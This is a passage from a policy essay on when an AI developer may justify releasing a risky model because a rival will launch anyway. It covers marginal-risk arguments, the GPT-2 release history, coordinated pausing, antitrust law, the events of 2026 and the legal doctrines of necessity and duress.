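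These mistakes are also likely to favor launching, because a company that wants to launch has reasons to overrate its own filters and underrate a competitor's. In A's case, the person estimating B's filters works for a company that is about to lose several large customers. GovAI makes a similar criticism of combining a promise to pause with an escape clause. It says this creates a perverse incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk is small "even when it wasn't".

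### How standards fall

Standards can fall even if A does everything honestly and gets the numbers right. Williams and colleagues describe a fast way and a slow way this can happen. In the fast version, one careless developer releases a model with weak filters, and the others weaken theirs within weeks to avoid losing ground. The least responsible company then sets the baseline for everyone. In the slow version, each developer accepts a small increase in risk that is defensible when considered alone, but nobody tracks the total.

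*marginal risk is bs* adds two arithmetic points to the slow version. First, if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10% a month, although no single company does anything that looks dramatic. Second, a company can get around any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. If A's policy forbids any release that adds more than 1 point, A can't release a model that adds 2 points, but it could release four models over a year, each adding half a point to the one before.

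A baseline fixed at an earlier date removes much of this problem. If A compares every model with the technology of 2023, neither B's launch nor A's own last release can make the next model look safer. But a developer that uses a fixed baseline has to accept that it may spend months on filters that protect nobody, because everyone who wants the dangerous help can already get it elsewhere. It could also report a comparison with current technology, so that readers can see how much of a reassuring result depends on other companies' recklessness.

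### GPT-2 and the expectation of replication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but declined to publish the full version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, says the company was worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI published the smallest version at once and larger ones later, releasing four sizes over nine months according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

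When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, many researchers said this was pointless because others would soon build the same thing. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. In June, Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, announced that he had done so, using about $43,000 worth of computing that Google had given him. His model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a model roughly equal to the full GPT-2, and Salesforce published a slightly larger one in September. OpenAI released the full version in November. The best record of these events is Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

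The sceptics were right that others would do it, but Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's decision still meant a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months longer to download a comparable model. A needs four months to repair its filters. Even if somebody else will eventually release a similar model, a delay can be useful because it may give the developer enough time for this kind of work.

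Other developers also reacted to what OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 thought people were overstating the danger but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues. NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but did not release the weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA feared bad publicity. If OpenAI had published in February because it assumed these companies would release their models anyway, its assumption would have been wrong.

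Leahy planned to publish his model, and a call with OpenAI's head of policy did not fully persuade him otherwise. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself hardly mattered, but that developers of far more dangerous models would one day need to be able to take their time. Leahy kept his model private because he didn't want to become the famous example of someone breaking the norm of giving developers that time. His model would have added very little risk, but he cared about how his example would affect other people's decisions, which an ordinary marginal risk calculation leaves out.

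Developers also influenced one another towards release. The team behind Grover, a similar model trained to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it, at first withheld its largest version. It published that version in September, before OpenAI had published its own, citing as one reason that other large models were already public. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of such models had also contributed to OpenAI's decision in November. In its report, OpenAI gave other reasons, including that it had found minimal evidence of misuse.

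GPT-2 is a limited guide to A's decision, since nobody thought it could start an epidemic and far more people could have built it. One of the Brown students thought a patient person could have trained a copy for under $10,000, so OpenAI had to worry that students anywhere in the world might do so. Only a few companies can build a model like A's, and A knows who they are, so A's forecast about its rivals is easier to check and its own conduct is more likely to influence them.

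### Models with downloadable weights

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make it more realistic to expect that others will replicate a model's capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the lead at 6 to 12 months, though it says it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

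A's argument is strongest if B has already published the weights of an equally capable model. B could not take the weights back, and users could remove its safeguards, so A would be right to treat B's model as a permanent part of the baseline. But not every misuser could switch to it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, though a skilled group could lower that barrier by publishing a version without safeguards. A terrorist organisation with engineers could probably use B's weights, but a lone novice might still find A's website much easier to use.

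A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them if it later finds that it misjudged the marginal risk. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI studied the model's risks in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Because it could do little after publication, OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", meaning the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. It compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with closed models. It tested the open-weight rivals as published, without training them further for harmful uses. Real attackers could do that training, so the comparison probably understates the rivals' capabilities and overstates the risk gpt-oss adds, which is safer than understating that risk.

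Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, propose basing the checks on an open-weight release on how it compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One at the same level would get standardised tests, and one well below would get lighter checks. This saves effort on models that add little. But if closed developers make rapid progress, a model that would have needed thorough testing last year could qualify for lighter checks this year, even though it is just as dangerous.

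They partly deal with this by also keeping absolute limits. A developer has to suspend a release that crosses a "red line", such as a serious biological threat, and should periodically review whether small increases have added up. Bengio and colleagues had warned in January 2025 that adding minor marginal risks indefinitely could lead developers to release an unacceptably dangerous technology. Combining a marginal test with an absolute limit seems much better than using a marginal test alone. A could then use comparisons with B to justify less testing, but not to justify releasing a model that was over the limit.

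### If the difference really is zero

Suppose, finally, that A's calculation is correct. B will certainly launch, misusers will switch freely, nobody will copy A, and A's release will make no difference to anyone's chance of dying in an epidemic. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether that would make the release permissible.

Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) includes a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime and each take the meal of one of its hundred villagers. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, yet all of them go hungry again. Glover thought that a bandit who takes a hundred beans this way does as much harm as one who takes a whole meal. Where many small acts add up to a harm, each person is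 responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could detect that fraction.

This is a good answer to developers who each add half a point of risk and call it negligible. It doesn't settle the case of perfect switching, because the fifth interchangeable model adds no risk, whereas each bandit's beans add to the total loss. Glover treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as a separate argument. He was willing to take it seriously when a person was truly replaceable, but thought people who used it tended to overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others.

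In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit answers that an act that makes no difference on its own can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the five-developer example with perfect switching, that group is all five, because any one of them is enough to create the 2% risk. A sixth reckless developer would only make the group larger, so the others would still be to blame.

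One reply, from Frank Jackson in the 1990s, is that a group can act wrongly without every member acting wrongly. On his view, what I ought to do depends on what other people will actually do, and if they are certain to fire, my holding back saves nobody. This is the best philosophical defence of A. But each of the five developers can use it, and then none of them has done wrong in creating a risk that they could have avoided together. Jackson could say that the group did wrong, but it is then hard to see whom to hold to account.

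Another reply is that no one ever knows the difference to be zero, so the question doesn't arise. Parfit himself warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high, and Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that an act that probably changes nothing may still have a small chance of triggering the harm. Suppose A is 90% sure that misusers can switch freely, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the models are independent dangers. The expected marginal risk of the fifth model is then about 0.18 points, or about 1,800 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill a million people. Critics of Kagan, such as Mark Budolfson, answer that the chance of triggering the harm can be far lower than a simple average, because large systems have slack. They may be right about a shopper who buys one more chicken, but A has much less reason to assume slack when there are only five developers and so much uncertainty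 about each of them.

Courts have had to decide similar cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career. Exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could correctly argue that its own precautions alone would not have prevented the illness, but in some jurisdictions a court would still hold all five liable.

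## What counts as a failure of coordination

Developers who want to deploy a dangerous model often say they have no choice because coordination has failed. Coordination fails when all parties would be better off if all held back, but each goes ahead because it cannot rely on the others to hold back. If developer B would rather race than see everyone pause, its interests conflict with developer A's, and more talking won't fix that. If A never seriously asked B to hold back, nobody knows which of these problems they have.

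### Three situations that people call a race

Suppose A and B must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to pause or go ahead. The table gives A's payoffs in two versions of this game, with higher numbers for outcomes A prefers. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 3 | 4 |
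| Go ahead | Pause | 4 | 3 |
| Go ahead | Go ahead | 2 | 2 |
| Pause | Go ahead | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by going ahead whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B reasons the same way, so both go ahead and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had paused.

The assurance game swaps the top two numbers. A would now rather pause with B than be alone on the market, perhaps because its directors are afraid of an epidemic. But A still doesn't want to pause alone, so its choice depends on how confident it is in B. If the probability that B pauses is p, pausing is worth 4p to A and going ahead is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which is p + 2. Pausing is better if p is above two thirds.

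That threshold is hard to meet if A has several rivals. If A needs four of them to pause, and each is independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all four pause is about 66%, just below the threshold. The threshold also depends on how bad it is to pause alone. If pausing alone is worth 1 to A instead of 0, A needs to be only 50% confident that a single rival will pause. A developer that exaggerates how bad it is to pause alone can therefore convince itself not to cooperate.

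In a prisoner's dilemma, A can't honestly say that B forced it to launch, because A would have launched even if B had paused. A can say that neither company would keep an unenforced promise to pause, but then it should be looking for someone to enforce one. In an assurance game, the problem is that each company doubts the other will pause. A can reduce B's doubt by saying what it will do and letting B check. If A was willing to pause with B but never said so, it helped to cause B's launch.

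The other possibility is that B wants the lead. It might think the danger is exaggerated, or it might be behind and need the time to catch up. It would then rather have both companies race than have both pause, so it would refuse any offer of mutual restraint. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, thinks the industry is more like this. He wrote in February 2026 that the prisoner's dilemma did not fit, because some companies, which he did not name, were not far behind the frontier and would see another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

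This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rival in a prisoner's dilemma also welcomes the other side's pause, which gives it a payoff of 4. We need to know whether the rival would accept an enforced joint pause, and we can't infer that from its reaction to a unilateral one. Karnofsky was also writing before the heads of several AI companies publicly endorsed a slower pace.

If he is right, A can't argue that coordination failed, because B never wanted what coordination would have achieved. A has to show instead that B's lead would be dangerous enough to justify the risk from A's own model, and that no government could restrain B.

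### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety several teams might give up when racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

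A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if anyone causes one. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks losing to a careful rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of Δ/e or lower. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%, and if it falls to 0.2, the leader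 can choose complete safety and still win.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. More information can also raise the risk. In a race between two teams with full enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages 67%, because teams that know they are nearly equal cut their safety to almost nothing.

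The information in the model is about capability, and the teams can't make agreements, so an inspector would have no promises to check. The model therefore isn't an argument against letting outsiders inspect AI companies. It suggests that developers should be more willing to share evidence about their safeguards than about how far ahead they are.

The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, which fits a race to automate AI research better than it fits two companies selling similar products. Enmity is the part of the model that applies most directly to A. A developer that tells its staff that a rival's victory would be a disaster gives them a reason to cut safety, even if the rival is careful.

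### What a developer should have tried

A developer that blames a coordination failure should have publicly offered to stop if others stopped, and given them a way to check that it had. It should also have worked for a joint pause triggered by test results, supported a law that would bind it too, and considered helping a rival instead of competing with it.

In a useful offer, the developer states what it will stop, who has to join, how long the pause will last and what would end it. If A published the proposal that B has ignored, B would have to explain its silence to customers and politicians. A would risk little as long as it could tell whether B had really paused, because a conditional offer commits A to pause only if B does.

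The offer also shows whether a developer wants a joint pause at all. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say, if he believes it, that an indefinite pause would be desirable provided all relevant parties joined. Amodei argues against a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That reason would not apply if those states joined the pause. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, might still apply. A developer that would refuse a pause even if everyone joined can't use the lack of a joint pause as an excuse, though it could still object that rivals refused to slow down.

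Rivals may distrust an offer to slow down if it comes from the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and a slowdown could preserve that lead. Karnofsky argues the opposite, that the leader is the most credible party to offer a draw because it has the most to give up. Both can be true, and a leader could make its offer more convincing by accepting terms that require it to give something up, such as sharing its safeguards during the pause.

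Checking compliance is easy for a public launch but hard for research. Amodei mainly proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He thinks they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Mowshowitz says companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make a limit on how fast it advances hard to enforce. These problems matter less for A and B, because each only needs to know whether the other has released a model and whether its filters work.

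The evaluators' independence also matters, because B has to trust whoever reports on A. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of its evaluators. Rivals might reasonably prefer an evaluator paid by a common fund or a government.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a plan for a joint pause. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research. Other developers are told of the failure and do the same. The first developer then studies what went wrong and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

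The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between developers, contracts with a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or law. The auditor would be the most useful to A, because the auditor would tell B that A's model had failed, and B would have to hold back its similar model while A repaired its filters.

This removes one of the worst features of a unilateral pause, that the company that tests most honestly is the only one held back by what it finds. But Alaga and Schuett don't settle how dangerous a capability must be or how similar two models must be, and B would have a strong incentive to say that its model was different. B might also object to stopping for four months because of a weakness in A's filters if its own filters worked. A fairer version would let B resume as soon as it passed the same test.

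Support for law should mean support for rules that would stop the developer in a case like A's, not just for "regulation" in general. A company that lobbied for weak rules would have undermined its own excuse. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and hire qualified independent evaluators. Amodei's November proposals go further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, they include mandatory tests by state agencies or licensed third parties, and a power to block training or deployment when capabilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Such a rule could stop both A and B at the same time.

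Helping a rival is the most demanding step. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

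In the race model, keeping OpenAI's promise would remove a team and reduce enmity, both of which make a disaster less likely. The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough. The promise also wouldn't require A to help B launch a model with bad filters. But A could still offer B its filters or some of its engineers, which might protect the public better than releasing a second dangerous model.

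In three weeks, A can publish its offer, call the authorities and ask an auditor to contact B, but it can't get a law passed. It should have started the slower work earlier, since a company that trains frontier models can foresee that one of them will be dangerous and that a rival will be close behind. If A waited until three weeks before B's launch, it is partly responsible for the shortage of time.

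### Competition law

A joint pause is an agreement between competitors to hold back a product, which is close to what competition law exists to prevent. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that these agreements raise significant problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, because they could look like deals to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing statute that shields some joint research would only partly protect them.

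Safety is not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

Even an offer can carry some legal risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its rival to end a price war through its chief executive's remarks on a call with analysts. An offer to pause until filters work has a very different purpose, but a cautious lawyer would still want to review it before the developer makes it.

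Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Critics suspect the industry's motive. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would protect established companies from newcomers who can't afford to comply. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) says that in any other industry people would call such an announcement a cartel.

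These are good reasons to keep an exemption narrow. It could cover safety thresholds and the length of a pause, exclude prices and customers, and require an official to be present. Alaga and Schuett suggest that passing notices through a third party could avoid some legal difficulty, since A and B would each deal with the auditor rather than with each other.

Competition law also leaves A free to pause alone, lobby for a law and ask the government to set the terms of a joint pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A can't use competition law as an excuse for never asking the government to approve a pact with B, even if it might be an excuse for not signing one.

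### The record of 2026

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes it as a call for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Fortune (2026) reported that the aim was to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Verification and common rules are roughly what an assurance game needs. But employees can't commit their employers, and they asked only for the capacity to slow down later.

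*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September, proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and negotiations with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Il Foglio notes that this step binds the company making the promise, while the other two are meant to bind competitors as well.

The replies came quickly. Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised the same kind of evaluators at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters and Nvidia's chief executive as a dissenter.

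Agreeing with an essay is easy, though. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about the dangers of internal deployment.

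On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may go. Amodei welcomed the accord but, according to InfoCom, argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

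The US and Chinese governments have made some progress. Amodei credits the White House with establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and with encouraging further cooperation. His September essay ranked possible agreements by difficulty, from a ban on obviously dangerous uses, through shared testing before release, to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A hotline is easier to agree on than any of these. IFP wants the two governments to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, which would be a more serious attempt at coordination.

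Trump has refused to slow down. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei wanted to block chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation. Whatever their merits, those export controls made his proposal look less like an offer of mutual restraint, so the hostile reaction is weak evidence of how China would respond to a more even-handed one.

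Developers can therefore fairly argue that binding law was out of reach in 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation had largely stalled. Developers could add that voluntary promises are fragile and that one careless company can spoil them.

Developers have a much weaker case that their rivals refused to coordinate. No company appears to have published an offer to stop a particular kind of training or deployment on stated terms, so none has had to reject one. There is also no public sign of a joint pause triggered by a failed test, or of OpenAI offering to assist a rival under its Charter. The companies did coordinate on evaluators, with OpenAI matching Anthropic's promise almost at once. That step required little sacrifice, so it doesn't prove that they would agree to a more demanding one, but it is evidence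 against the idea that rivals only ever exploit each other's restraint. Some developers also paused work on their own during the year, which could have been an opportunity for a joint offer.

Developers barely tried to coordinate with each other in 2026. There was an attempt to coordinate through the US government, but the president blocked the most important part. A developer that claims coordination failed should specify which kind it means, because the president's refusal to slow the industry down did not stop A from making B a public offer.

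The legal route may also reopen. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If every Democrat voted for an AI safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, or eleven Republican senators and up to forty House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks an override would be hard at today's level of public concern, but he sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

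The proposals before Congress differ a lot. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei's plan would allow development to continue, but might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. Rivals could do the same today without a new law, and whether they do will be better evidence of their willingness to coordinate than their replies to the essay.

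## How necessity differs from commercial pressure

Suppose A has published its offer to wait, B has turned it down, and no law is coming in time. To claim necessity, A still has to show that releasing its model would prevent a greater harm than it risks. Necessity justifies breaking a rule when doing so is the only way to prevent a greater harm. A's sales staff want the release because of commercial pressure, which is the prospect of losing revenue, customers, investors or market position by waiting. Both reasons lead to the same release, and A's directors may not know which one persuaded them.

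### What the law requires

Criminal lawyers have worked out the idea of necessity in the most detail. *Justification*, Morawetz's encyclopedia article on the necessity defence, gives the examples of a lost hiker who breaks into an empty house to survive an ice storm and a firefighter who destroys private property to make a firebreak. Both people have a choice, even though the defence is called necessity. The law justifies their actions because they choose the lesser evil, and they lose the defence if they know of a less harmful option.

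In the United States, discussions of the necessity defence usually start with section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote for legislatures to adapt. The section justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid an evil to himself or someone else, if that evil is greater than the one the broken law exists to prevent. It does not apply if the law already deals with the specific situation, or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the defence.

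*Choice of evils* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes follows the Code closely but also requires the harm to be imminent. New York's statute is stricter, and international law has its own rule for states that break their obligations.

| Rule | Must the threat be imminent? | How must the harms compare? | What if the actor helped cause the emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | No | The harm avoided must be greater | A reckless or negligent actor has no defence to offences that require only recklessness or negligence |
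| Hawaii | Yes | The harm avoided must be greater | As in the Code |
| New York | Yes | The harm avoided must clearly outweigh the other, by ordinary standards of intelligence and morality | No defence if the actor was at fault |
| International law, for states | Yes, and grave | The act must not seriously impair another state's essential interests | No defence |

A strict version of necessity has five conditions. The threat must be grave and imminent, there must be no less harmful alternative, the act must be likely to avert the threat, it must do less harm than it prevents, and the person acting must not have created the emergency.

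Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, and he calls the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere". He thinks the drafters underestimated how strongly judges and the public opposed the idea. The Code is therefore a useful, careful statement of what necessity means, but it isn't evidence that societies accept the defence.

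The Code excludes situations that the law already covers, which matters a lot for safety policies. Morawetz says courts generally refuse the defence if the legislature foresaw the claim and rejected it. Protesters who trespass to stop a war can't plead that the war is the greater evil, because the government has already decided otherwise. Similarly, a developer that wrote its safety policy while competing with several other companies knew that one of them might launch first. It should meet the conditions of any exception it wrote for that event, and if it wrote none, it can hardly call a rival's launch an unforeseen emergency.

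The law allows for honest mistakes if they are reasonable. A man who tackles an actor playing Brutus because he reasonably thinks the stabbing is real can still plead necessity. But he doesn't get to decide how much each harm matters. Likewise, A could still have a defence if it was reasonably mistaken about how weak B's filters are, but not if it had decided that its customers were worth more than strangers' lives.

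### Temptation and necessity

The best-known necessity case began when the yacht Mignonette sank in 1884 and left four people adrift in a small boat. LegalFly's *R v. Dudley and Stephens (1884)* recounts that after about 20 days, Captain Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, and ate his body to survive. The third man refused to take part. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker, who was much weaker, would probably have died before them. In the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, five judges still held that the killing was murder.

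Parker had threatened nobody. The judges relied on Lord Hale, an earlier authority on criminal law, who thought that a man under attack could kill his attacker but had to die himself rather than kill an innocent person. They also asked how anyone could compare the value of lives, and objected that a plea of necessity left the decision to "him who is to profit by it". They accepted that the temptation had been terrible but said that temptation was not necessity. They left any mercy to the Crown, which commuted the death sentences to six months' imprisonment.

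A resembles Dudley and Stephens in two ways. The strangers whom its release would endanger have done nothing to A, and A would profit from its own finding that the release was necessary. The comparison is partly unfair to A, because Dudley and Stephens deliberately killed a particular boy, while A would raise the chance that somebody else kills people. That difference matters, but it doesn't remove the problem. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, argues that people face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something that they foresee will kill innocent people, even if they don't intend the deaths.

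### Lesser evils

Philosophers usually discuss lesser-evil justifications using the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most think she may divert it. Far fewer think she may push a man in front of the trolley to stop it, or that a surgeon may kill a healthy person to give his organs to eight dying patients. Using someone's death as a means is harder to justify than causing it as a side effect.

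Any deaths from A's model would be a side effect, so A's case is closer to diverting the trolley. But the bystander knows that she will save five people, and she gains nothing. A is guessing how many people it would save and how many it would kill, and it would make money, so it should deploy only if the harm it expects to prevent is much greater than the harm it risks.

Frowe, in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), argues that the bystander is ordinarily required to divert the trolley, because people have a duty to rescue others unless it demands too great a sacrifice. If she is right, and the release really is the lesser evil, A would ordinarily have to make it even at a moderate loss, so A can't invoke necessity only when a release is profitable. Other philosophers reply that the reasons for and against diverting can be roughly balanced in a wide range of cases, so the bystander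 may do either. On their view, A could decline an unprofitable release without being inconsistent. Still, if a developer judges releases necessary only when they are profitable, probably few of those releases are rescues.

### Dirty hands and supreme emergency

A lesser-evil justification implies that the person did nothing wrong overall. In his 1973 essay *Political Action*, Walzer considered the more troubling possibility that every available option is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes his examples, which include a leader who has a suspected terrorist tortured to prevent hundreds of deaths, and a good candidate who promises school construction contracts to a corrupt party boss in return for votes. Walzer thought such politicians could be right to act but would still be guilty and should be penalized. Kai Nielsen thought this was confused,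 and said that a politician who chooses the lesser of two evils may feel guilty without being guilty.

Walzer later came to think that dirty hands were permissible only in a "supreme emergency", when a community's survival is at stake. His example was the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory looked likely. He thought the same bombing was simply immoral later in the war, when that danger had passed.

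A company's bankruptcy isn't a supreme emergency in Walzer's sense, since its staff survive and can find other jobs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Walzer struggles to explain why only states may invoke a supreme emergency, so A isn't ruled out just because it is a company. If B's model threatened a whole society with an epidemic, A could cite that threat, but not its own losses, to justify deployment.

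Walzer was also suspicious of people who say they have tried everything. He said that terrorists' last resort was "just last for the sake of the excuse". A developer that says it has tried everything after sending its rival one unanswered proposal is open to the same charge.

An aid agency that leaves may abandon people whom nobody else will feed, while most of A's customers could buy a similar model from B. This difference weakens the comparison to an aid agency that A's defenders might prefer to make, although the two cases do have something in common. In refugee camps in the Congo, armed groups exploited the food and medicine that aid agencies brought, so the agencies had to choose between abandoning hungry people and helping to prolong the fighting. Jennifer Rubenstein calls this "spattered hands" because other people do much of the soiling, as terrorists do when they misuse a model.

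### Duress

Some developers that plead necessity are describing duress. A person acts under duress when a threat is so serious that someone of reasonable firmness would give in to it. Duress can excuse an act but not justify it. Morawetz adds that the threat must be to life or physical safety, whereas a threat to property can support a necessity defence.

People who assist a justified act do nothing wrong, but an excuse is personal and doesn't cover helpers who weren't under threat themselves. If A's directors released the model under duress, the company that rents computing power to them couldn't use their excuse.

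George Fletcher and other critics find the distinction between necessity and duress artificial, and Fletcher notes that foreign legal systems rarely make it. Ordinary commercial pressure is not duress in any case, because a customer who threatens to leave isn't threatening anyone's physical safety.

### Why lost sales are not enough

Suppose A expects to lose $200 million in sales during the four months its engineers need. A would bear the loss, but that alone doesn't rule out necessity. The Code covers harm to oneself, and a person's stake in the outcome doesn't matter as long as the harm avoided is greater.

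Lost sales don't establish necessity because the harm avoided is much smaller than the harm risked. If releasing now adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people, the release adds 1,000 expected deaths. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they write regulations. At that rate, the expected harm is over $10 billion, or 50 times A's loss.

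Society would lose even less than the $200 million, because many of A's customers would buy from B. Morawetz's example of an unacceptable comparison is a captain who saves a cargo of valuable paintings and lets passengers drown. That captain has a better excuse than A, because the paintings would otherwise be lost to everyone, while much of A's lost revenue would go to another company.

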